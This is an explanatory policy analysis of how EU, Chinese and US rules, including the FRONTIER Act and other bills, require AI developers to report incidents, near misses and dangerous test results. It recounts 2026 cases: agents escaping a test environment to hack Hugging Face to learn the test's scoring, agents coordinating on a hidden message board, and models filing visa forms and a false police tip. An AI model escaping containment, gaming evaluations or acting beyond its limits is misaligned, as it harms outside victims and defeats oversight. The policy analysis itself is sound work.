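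OpenAI's conduct suggests that it reads the duty narrowly. It reported the Hugging Face break-in. But it filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online registry of software packages that its agents targeted in May 2026, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent security researchers revealed that case and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm that they had. The company also didn't report a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. It may have judged these cases not serious enough to report, rather than wanted to hide them. But if the company can make that judgment itself, the AI Office may have to learn of such cases from the press.

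### Incidents during internal tests

Whether the Act applies to such incidents is also disputed. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which draws on a Euronews report, says that legal experts doubt whether the Act covers the break-ins of summer 2026. A Commission official, however, said that the Act can apply if a model's escape from its test environment affects the EU market.

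OpenAI's duty to report the Hugging Face incident may have depended on the release date of one model. An internal OpenAI model, which the company said it did not intend to release, played the main part in the attack. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July 2026, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. Bastians and Herbosch argue that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, because the definition includes indirect causes. A useful report then had to cover the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument that it did not have to report.

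To close this gap, Bastians and Herbosch suggest extending the duty to internal models whose actions have a substantial and foreseeable effect in the EU. They acknowledge that the current Act may not support this.

### The scientific panel's alerts

The AI Office can also learn of a danger from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts that the Commission appointed in June 2026. Members serve for two years and advise on systemic risks, model classification and evaluation methods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*.

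Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a contact at the developer. The Commission can then demand documents or examine the model, but does not have to.

Alerts are better suited to capability findings than the duty to report incidents is, because an alert requires no incident or harm. If panel members learned that a model could take over well-defended servers, they could raise an alert based on the test result alone, whether or not the developer had reported it.

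The panel might not learn of the result, because developers have no duty to report to it. It can ask the Commission to request information on its behalf, but someone must first suspect there is something to ask about. Some members work close to frontier AI development. The list in Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* includes Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of the testing organisation Apollo Research, as well as Bengio, Anderljung and Herbosch himself. People who test models for developers may hear of dangers early, but their contracts may stop them from sharing what they learn.

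No qualified alert appears to have become public by early December 2026. So far the panel has had more influence by helping to write the AI Office's questions.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Before August 2026, the Commission relied on AI companies to cooperate voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, while the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without agreeing on access. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that officials said in late July that both companies had told them about the summer's break-ins before they became public.

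Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand documents and information under Article 91 and to evaluate models itself under Article 92. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

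The AI Office first used these powers in late August. It asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Arab48 reports that they included Chinese companies.

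It is uncertain whether these first requests were binding. Mondaq describes requests for information as legally binding in general, but also says that, for AI systems, companies need not answer a "simple" request and can be fined only if they choose to answer and the answer is wrong or misleading. A request made by formal decision carries more force. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". He dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August, a Saturday. A developer might still hesitate to ignore even a simple request, because the Act allows fines for failing to comply with a request under Article 91.

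In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the company had since changed in its risk assessment and safety practices. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, describes this as an investigation into their agents' attacks on other firms. The Commission reportedly considered the information the companies had volunteered insufficient. The scientific panel contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November.

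These questions cover much more than the incident duty does. The AI Office can ask about a breach of containment that harmed no one, so the companies cannot answer simply by saying that an episode was not a "serious incident". The Commission can therefore learn about near misses without waiting for a court to interpret Article 3(49). But a request covers only the companies it is sent to, and officials sent this one months after the first break-ins. As of October, the Commission had found no infringement and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx.

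### China's cybersecurity incident rules

China's main reporting rules are about networks rather than AI models. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued its Measures for the Administration of National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November. They apply to network operators, which include anyone who runs a network in China or provides services over one. This covers banks as well as companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public.

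The measures define a cybersecurity incident as an event that harms networks, information systems or their data and negatively affects the state, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, a software flaw, an equipment failure, human error or a natural disaster. The regulator sorts incidents into four grades, and operators must report those in the top three. The lowest reportable grade covers, for example, a leak of personal information about more than a million people or a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000), an amount far below California's threshold for property damage.

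The deadlines are in hours:

- Most operators must report to the internet regulator's provincial office within four hours.
- Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids and payment systems, have one hour to tell the police and the authority responsible for their sector.
- Central government and Communist Party bodies have two hours to tell their own cybersecurity offices.

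An operator that does not yet know the cause can report the basic facts first and add the rest later. It must send a full account within 30 days of dealing with the incident. An operator that hides an incident or reports it late can expect a heavier penalty if serious harm follows. An operator that took reasonable precautions and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none.

These rules do not cover test findings. The server takeover in the example harmed no working network and had no effect on society or the economy, so there would be no incident to grade. If the model had escaped and damaged a Chinese company's systems, that company would have to report the attack once the damage passed the threshold. It is less clear whether the developer would have to report it, because the duty seems to fall on the operator whose network suffers the incident. The regulator might then learn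 of a dangerous model from the company it harmed, which might not know that an AI system was responsible.

Other Chinese rules also leave most capability findings unreported. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop producing it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment before launch. These assessments give officials some test results in advance, but they deal mostly with what a model may say to the public, not whether it can break into a network. If the test in the example had exposed an unknown flaw in a commercial product, China's rule on software vulnerabilities might apply, but that rule concerns the flaw, not the model that found it.

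## What does the US federal government require, and what would the bills in Congress change?

For about a year, the US government required companies to send it the results of safety tests on their most powerful models, even if they had not released the model and nothing had gone wrong. No state law requires this today. President Donald Trump ended the requirement in January 2025, and Congress has not passed a law to replace it. The White House now tells companies that they must report incidents, but it has named no penalty for those that don't. Several bills would create a legal duty to report, and one of the main disputes is whether it should override the state laws.

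### Compulsory test reports, 2024–2025

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its reporting rules relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information from companies.

The order covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, public health or safety. It gave three examples of dangerous abilities: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold that California later used. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the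 threshold was 10^23 operations.

Companies developing or planning to develop such models had to report on their training runs, who held the models' weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. Operators of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

The reports began in January 2024. The Greek technology outlet InfoCom wrote at the time that developers had to share information about their systems with the Commerce Department. The department also proposed requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their servers to train powerful models that could serve malicious purposes.

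In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reports regular. Each quarter, a company would have had to tell the bureau whether it was training a covered model or planned to within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, including about red-team results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

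This scheme would have covered the earlier example, in which a model took over a server on a closed test network. The takeover was a test result about an ability that the order named, and companies had to report such results even if the model had caused no harm and had not been released. But a company that discovered the ability just after answering one set of questions could have waited months before it had to tell anyone.

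Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the department never finalised the rule. The Defense Production Act generally keeps such answers confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how useful the reports were. No court decided whether a law about industrial readiness could support a permanent duty to report test results. A president could try the same approach again if the relevant parts of the act, which Congress must renew periodically, were in force.

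### What federal law requires now

No general federal law requires developers to report dangerous behaviour when they discover it. CNA, a Singapore-based news network, explained in September 2026 that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it. The exceptions come from laws that apply to companies in general:

- A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.
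- All 50 states, and federal laws for sectors such as health care and finance, require notice when certain personal data leaks.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that misrepresents how safe its AI is, for instance by hiding known weaknesses.

None of these would reliably cover even a serious break-in. The rule for listed companies covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems, so a developer whose model attacked somebody else might have nothing to disclose. The rule may soon matter more for AI, since Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, as Hoefer notes. The FTC has more power to act against a company that makes a misleading statement than against one that stays silent.

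Before the break-ins of summer 2026, the Trump administration considered an executive order that would have set up voluntary reporting for advanced AI releases. The president delayed it because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The White House issued a slimmed-down order a few weeks later. In September, its new framework for overseeing the most powerful models still had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by their unreleased models, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The White House planned to keep the framework secret.

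### The White House demand of October 2026

The administration's position became stricter on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted visa applications to the State Department. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported a statement by the White House's Super Intelligence Force. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the statement said that all AI companies must disclose security incidents involving their models and repair the damage, as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. The statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement.

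A legal duty has to come from a statute, or from a regulation or order that a statute authorises, so a White House task force cannot create one just by announcing it. The government's conduct over the following week also suggests that the demand had no such basis. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules. The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists "Notify Government" as one of ten voluntary practices. As late as 17 October, the task force was still only considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk.

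A company that ignored the demand would therefore probably break no reporting law. But it is a federal crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to the government, even in a voluntary report. Hiding a fact can also break that law, but a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Safavian* (2008) that this requires a legal duty to disclose the fact. So a developer could be prosecuted for telling officials that its model had never left the test network when it knew otherwise, but probably not for silence alone.

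The government has other ways to put pressure on a company. Axios reports that in June 2026 the administration forced Anthropic to abruptly cut off access to one of its most advanced models. After that, a developer might well report an incident even if no law required it to. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, recounts that the task force's leaders also warned that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility.

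Prosecutors may add to that pressure. The Justice Department announced an AI task force on 5 November to coordinate its criminal and civil cases and write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*). The task force enforces existing law, which sets no reporting deadline, so it could pursue a company for fraud or for a hack but not for reporting late. The guidance will also cover how prosecutors evaluate companies' compliance measures. In other fields, prosecutors already treat companies that report their own misconduct more leniently, and a similar policy here would give developers a reason to do the same.

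This pressure can produce reports quickly, but companies cannot easily tell what it requires. "Immediately" is not a fixed deadline, and without a precise definition of an incident, each developer must guess whether a near miss or a worrying test result counts. A cautious developer might report too much, while another might report only what it expects to leak.

### The process assigned to Emil Michael

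The task force assigned Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design a reporting process. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* quotes the White House's plan for "early warnings and systemized notifications to the government" about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and "other issues". Somebody can discover a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, without causing any harm, so the process could cover more than incidents. "Early warnings" might extend to dangerous capabilities found in tests.

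On 12 November Michael told the task force about progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. No protocol appears to have become public by early December.

Participants in the November meeting also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. These victims may learn of an attack before the AI developer does, or when the developer has not disclosed it. But their willingness to report depends partly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects some defensive monitoring that might otherwise break surveillance laws. That law was due to expire in December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). If Congress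 let it lapse, companies would have less legal protection just as the government was asking them for more reports.

The task force has 120 days to settle its recommendations, but accounts differ on when that period began. MeriTalk counts from 4 October, when Trump set up the task force, which gives a deadline of 1 February 2027. Stan counts from 15 October, when its charter was adopted, which gives 12 February. The recommendations will be advice to the president, and a binding duty would still need a legal basis.

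### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill whose text is dated 22 July. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill, which he wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would create an under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department to receive the reports.

The bill's four kinds of "critical safety incident" resemble those in California, New York and Illinois, but two are much wider: "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" and "loss of control of such model". The state laws require death or injury in both cases, but the bill does not, so the theft of a model's weights would be reportable even if no one was hurt.

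The break-in at Hugging Face would probably count too, as a loss of control. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that it never lost control of agents it could switch off. The other two kinds of incident are closely modeled on those in the state laws.

The bill defines a "large frontier developer" as a company that, over the past three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This definition would cover many start-ups that spend heavily but fall below the states' $500 million revenue threshold.

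The bill also requires the largest companies, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). An IVO is a body that the government licenses to assess whether a developer keeps catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. Some of the reports in the table below come from the IVO.

| Trigger | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient |
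|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | Any frontier developer | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Under secretary for AI security |
| Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Any frontier developer | 24 hours from discovery | A law enforcement agency |
| Internal use of frontier models | Large frontier developer | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | Under secretary |
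| Release of a new or substantially modified model | Any frontier developer | On or before release | The public, with an unredacted copy to the under secretary |
| New information or abilities that undermine an earlier assessment | IVO | 7 days from its determination | Under secretary and developer |
| Inadequate control of a risk, creating an imminent catastrophic risk | IVO | 72 hours from its determination | Secretary of commerce |

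The seven-day report is the closest the bill comes to a duty to report a capability finding. An IVO must file one if, in light of "new information, emergent model capabilities, or material changes", it decides that an earlier favourable assessment no longer holds. For example, an IVO might have judged a company's safeguards adequate on the assumption that its model could not break into well-defended servers. If the IVO then saw the test in which the model took over the server, it might have to tell the government within a week, even if no incident had occurred and the model had not been released.

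But the IVO would have to learn of the test first. The developer must give it access to records and systems "upon request", and the bill does not require the developer to tell the IVO about each worrying result as it appears. The IVO could also decide that the result did not change its assessment. And the duty covers only the largest developers, so a smaller company whose model passed the same test could wait until its next internal-use summary or the model's release to report the result.

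Penalties would be heavier than in California. A developer that broke the reporting rules would face up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a report ten days late could cost up to $10 million. The US attorney general could sue, as could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the incident reports and internal-use summaries.

The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending". A test result could be evidence of such a risk before anyone was hurt. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final, renewable one 90 days. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could mean up to ten years in prison.

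These orders would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the administration wanted to cut off access to a model as it did in June 2026, and this risk was its reason, it would have to explain the decision in writing and let the company challenge it. This would protect developers from sudden informal pressure, which might make them more willing to report bad news.

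### Other proposals in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu is promoting, focuses on what happens after an incident begins. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) quotes its requirement that companies "[m]aintain a technical capability" to shut down their AI systems. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, which is a later trigger than the FRONTIER Act's. An official who had seen only the server test could consider an order under the FRONTIER Act but would probably have no power under Lieu's bill, because the model had not caused an incident.

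Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework, which is not yet a bill, would go furthest on capabilities. According to Crowell & Moring, it would require developers to promptly report material safety and security incidents, including "dangerous cyber capabilities", failures of critical safeguards, loss of control over agents and unsafe recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones. Under a literal reading, the server takeover could be reportable as soon as the developer knew of it. But a successful test is not usually called an "incident", so a final text would need to clarify whether it counts.

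CNA describes another bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Representative Deborah Ross's AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act takes a voluntary approach and would make it easier to report and track flaws in AI systems.

### Should a federal rule displace state duties?

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would pre-empt state law by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The ban covers state laws that would require developers to disclose the results of tests for catastrophic risk. States therefore could not require developers to report capability findings as soon as they make them, which the bill itself does not require.

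The bill's effect on the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois is less clear. "New" could refer to obligations that states create after the bill passes, which would leave those three laws unaffected. But the ban prohibits states from acting to "adopt or enforce" such laws, and the word "enforce" suggests that it also covers laws already in place. A court would probably have to decide.

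If the ban does reach existing laws, it could temporarily reduce reporting. The July text would put the ban into effect as soon as the bill became law, but would give the under secretary 180 days to set up the channel for incident reports. For up to six months, developers might not have to file either the state or the federal report, apart from the 24-hour notice to law enforcement. Congress could fix this by delaying the ban until the federal channel opened.

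Companies have wanted a single federal rule for some time. In March 2025 Google urged the Trump administration to support pre-emption, which it said "would ensure a unified national framework for frontier AI models" focused on national security, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. Without a single rule, the same engineers may have to contain the model after a break-in, warn the victims and write reports to California, New York and Illinois under different deadlines. A federal office could also compare reports from every developer and, unlike most state offices, check them against classified intelligence.

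But a federal duty could provide most of these benefits without displacing state duties. All three states can accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, so a good federal rule could end most of the duplicate paperwork. Pre-emption matters most where a state wants to require more than Congress does, such as a shorter deadline or a reporting trigger based on test results.

The value of a single rule also depends on what it requires. Transformer noted that it was unclear what Google wanted its national framework to contain, and Google asked the government in its submission to avoid "overbroad disclosure requirements". A weak federal rule that displaced the states' laws would leave officials with less information than they have now.

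A new administration can quickly end a reporting scheme created by executive order, as the revocation of Biden's order shows. A statute is harder to undo, but an administration that disliked it could enforce it lightly. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by letting state attorneys general receive reports and sue, so a developer could not rely on federal inaction. It would not give the same access to reports to bodies such as California's Office of Emergency Services, which would have to respond to a disaster. States could still set rules for the AI systems they buy, and might be able to make reporting a condition of their contracts.

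Trahan is now reworking the bill to narrow its pre-emption of state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would displace only state AI laws that are less stringent than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

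This would turn the federal rule into a minimum that states could exceed. If the new version kept the July definition of an incident, California's reporting rule would be weaker than the federal one, because it has a narrower trigger and a deadline of 15 days instead of 72 hours. A state that required developers to report capability findings within a day could keep its rule. Some state rules would be harder to compare, such as Illinois's, which sends every report to an official who can sue the developer. A court might have to decide whether that makes the rule stricter or only different.

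### What the November election changed

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. From January they will control the committees that decide which AI bills advance. Party figures and outside groups have signalled that they will look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Scott Wiener, a new member who wrote SB 53 as a California state senator, wants independently verified safety standards in federal law.

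A Democratic majority cannot pass a reporting law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to support one. Trump could also veto it, and neither chamber has the two-thirds Democratic majority needed to override him. He has rejected calls for more AI regulation, arguing that it would hold America back in competition with China. Trahan's choice is therefore difficult, because a version without strong pre-emption may suit her party better, but losing Obernolte could cost Republican votes that the bill needs.

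The bills will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Crowell & Moring expects both parties to show interest in AI safety but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write AI bills and look into the causes of AI incidents as they happen.

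States may act before Congress does. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of the government in six more states. If some of those states pass reporting laws in 2027, developers will have more duties to track and a stronger reason to ask Congress for a single rule. More state officials will then also have a law to defend against pre-emption.

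## Should the duty start at harm, at a near miss or at a test result?

Lawmakers can require developers to report a danger once a model has caused harm, once there has been a near miss, or once a test shows that the model could do serious damage. An earlier trigger gives officials more time to act, but it makes developers report things that are harder to define and more often turn out to be harmless. Four cases from 2026 show how much the choice of trigger matters.

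### The four cases

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July an agent OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems used an unknown flaw in the test environment to reach the open internet. It then spent five days breaking into outside computers on its way into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI called the episode a "significant security incident", according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

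OpenAI also breached the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. TechRadar lists the breach among the unauthorised actions AI agents took during training or evaluations.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites when they should not have. One model filed the 20 incomplete visa applications. Anderson's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* explains that another, Claude Haiku 4.5, was asked to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a false tip that someone matching a description had been near a crime scene. A spam filter caught the tip before detectives saw it. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than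 the break-ins it disclosed over the summer.

**A dangerous test result** can occur without any event, as in the earlier example of a model that took over a server on a closed test network at its testers' request. A developer can disclose such a finding voluntarily. For example, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, it said the model was too powerful to release widely.

### Which laws would require a report

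The table applies the definitions from the preceding sections to the four cases. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, and the FRONTIER Act is a bill, so their entries show what would have happened if their wording had been in force.

| | Hugging Face break-in | Medicare portal | Visa forms and false tip | Test result, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | No, according to California officials | Probably not, without death, injury or $1 billion in damage | No | No, though a summary of internal-use risk may include it |
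| EU AI Act, read literally | Probably not | Unclear; a breach of data protection duties might count | No | No |
| EU AI Act, on a broad reading of the Commission's guidelines | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Possibly, depending on what the agent reached | Probably not | No, though code signatories should include it in the model report |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Probably, as a loss of control | Probably, for the same reason | Arguable | Not from the developer, but perhaps from its outside verifier |
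| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance (voluntary) | Yes, as a control incident | Yes, if nobody instructed the access | Probably for the visa forms; less clear for the tip | No |

China's network rules would require a report only if one of these events damaged a network in China.

The false tip shows how narrow the American definitions are. The three states count only a model's deception of its own developer, so a model could send false evidence to police forces across the country without this counting as deception. Anthropic also said the model seemed to be producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone.

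Some laws also exclude events that happen during tests. The three states' exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception is sensible, since testers often tempt a model to deceive them, and deception they elicit on purpose is not an accident. The exclusion would not clearly cover the Hugging Face case, because that evaluation tested hacking, not deception. The EU's exclusion for testing before release is broader, though it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A developer might argue that a test it designed to run offline was never "real-world" testing, even after its agents had reached the internet.

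All three real events began inside a developer's own tests or training, so a reporting law with a broad exclusion for testing would miss the events that led politicians to demand more reporting. A better rule would exclude only events that stay inside the test. If a model reaches someone else's system, it makes little difference to the victim that the model was being tested at the time.

### What a deadline that runs from discovery misses

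Even where an event counts, the deadline usually starts when the developer discovers it. Hoefer notes that several clocks run in such cases.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Report | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Same week | About two weeks at most |
| Medicare portal | – | – | – | 84 days |
| Visa forms | One in May, 19 in August | During a review that began in July | 8 October | More than four months for the first; five to ten weeks for the rest |
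| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 81 days |

According to the dates in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to tell the police. If the tip had been reportable, the company would have met California's 15-day deadline, which would have run until 13 October, but missed New York's 72-hour deadline by six days. Neither deadline would have covered the 72 days before Anthropic found the tip, which were almost nine-tenths of the delay.

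The Medicare figure doesn't show how quickly OpenAI reported the breach after discovering it. OpenAI told Australia within four days if it discovered the breach on day 80, but waited more than ten weeks if it discovered it on day 10. Officials need the date of discovery to tell the difference, yet California's form requires only the date of the incident.

Accounts differ on when the visa forms were filed. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, drawing on the Washington Post, dates them to May and August 2026, as does Hoefer. But PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), citing a State Department official, dates 19 of them to August 2025, which would make the delay about 14 months. The 2026 dates seem more likely, since two accounts place the single May form before the other 19 or treat the two months as one episode.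 Requiring companies to report all three dates to an official would leave less room for such confusion.

"Discovery" can be hard to date. In a follow-up letter about Anthropic's summer break-ins, the Office of Rep. Casar asked whether anyone at the company or its testing partner, Irregular, had noticed unexpected network traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. If an engineer saw the traffic in June but did not understand it, the company could say that it discovered the incident in July. According to TechRadar, Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May, so a deadline that ran from confirmation would not have started until September.

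A reporting deadline can't simply start when the event happens, because a company can't report something it doesn't know about. New York's "reasonable belief" standard stops a developer from waiting for certainty, but it doesn't stop it from failing to look for incidents. Legislators could start the deadline when a developer with reasonable monitoring would have found the event. That would be fairer to victims, although a regulator would have to decide what monitoring was reasonable, probably after something had gone wrong.

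### The case for waiting until harm

Harm is the easiest trigger to apply. A death or a wrecked server leaves evidence that people outside the company can see, so a developer can't easily dispute that something happened. The regulator receives few reports, and most of them deserve attention. A harm trigger also depends least on the developer noticing the problem. For example, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

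The comparison with other dangerous industries can support this approach. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues that frontier AI is a "security-critical" sector, like civilian nuclear power, aviation and some life sciences research, and proposes a mandatory incident regime for AI systems after deployment. The events of 2026 suggest that starting at deployment is too late, because OpenAI did not intend to release its main model in the Hugging Face attack.

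A more basic problem with a harm trigger is that harm depends partly on luck. The Philadelphia tip did no damage because the police website's spam filter caught it. If the filter had failed, detectives might have spent days on an invented lead or questioned someone who happened to match the description, even though the model would have behaved the same way. A duty triggered by harm therefore depends on the victim's defences as well as the model's behaviour, and a regulator needs to know about the behaviour to judge whether developers can control their models.

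A duty that starts at harm starts too late when the first serious event could be a disaster. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a report filed after the weapon's first successful use would help investigators but could not prevent the deaths it had caused. Waiting for harm is much easier to justify when harms are small and frequent, because people can recover and learn from them.

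### The case for near misses and failures of control

According to Hoefer, the GovAI paper on incident reporting recommends that reporting regimes cover near misses and encourage candid, early reports. He argues that near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows a single failure. Collected reports would also show which safeguards catch problems and which alarming events rarely lead to harm.

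If the 2026 dates are right, for example, the model filed one visa form in May and another 19 in August. The first form hurt nobody, so a duty that starts at harm would not have covered it, but it showed that the model would look for the real form when the practice copy failed. If Anthropic had noticed and fixed this in May, the later forms might never have reached the State Department. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts in July, but it started with cybersecurity tests and only later extended the search to less serious cases.

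The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA has the most detailed official definitions of these events. A "control incident" requires "significant uninstructed actions" that breach the operator's limits. According to National Law Review, those limits can be explicit or implicit, and must define the task or keep it under human oversight.

The guidance separates control incidents from ordinary cybersecurity incidents. In a cybersecurity incident, someone attacks a system or its information, while in a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem. The Hugging Face break-in was both, but an agent that moves money without permission or operates a machine in an unauthorised way can cause a control incident without hacking anything. Hoefer points out that nobody outside the company has to be affected, so the definition does not depend on luck as a harm trigger does.

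It would still need work before a legislature could adopt it. "Significant" leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. "Uninstructed" is also hard to apply, as the Philadelphia case shows. Anthropic had told the model to invent tasks for random websites and carry them out, so a lawyer could argue that it was following instructions when it filled in the form. The better argument is that an implicit rule prohibited sending false information to the police, but a company might not want to make that argument to its regulator.

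The definition of "uninstructed" also excludes actions directed by an adversary. If an outsider hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them (a "prompt injection"), the guidance treats the resulting action as instructed. The TechRadar columnist criticises this as a blind spot. The exclusion makes sense for researchers who study why agents leave their assigned tasks, because obeying a malicious web page is a different failure from breaking out without any prompting. But it would be a poor basis for a compulsory report, because the developer would have to find the cause before it knew whether the rule applied, and that investigation could run past the reporting deadline.

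Identifying a near miss is also difficult, because it requires a judgement about what might have happened. Wei and Heim acknowledge that their working definition may not be precise enough to apply directly. Suppose an agent tries to enter a hundred restricted systems on a company's own network and fails each time. Engineers may disagree about whether this is a hundred near misses or proof that the access controls work. A law could reduce the disagreement by listing observable events to report, such as an agent trying to reach an address outside its permitted network or interfering with a monitor.

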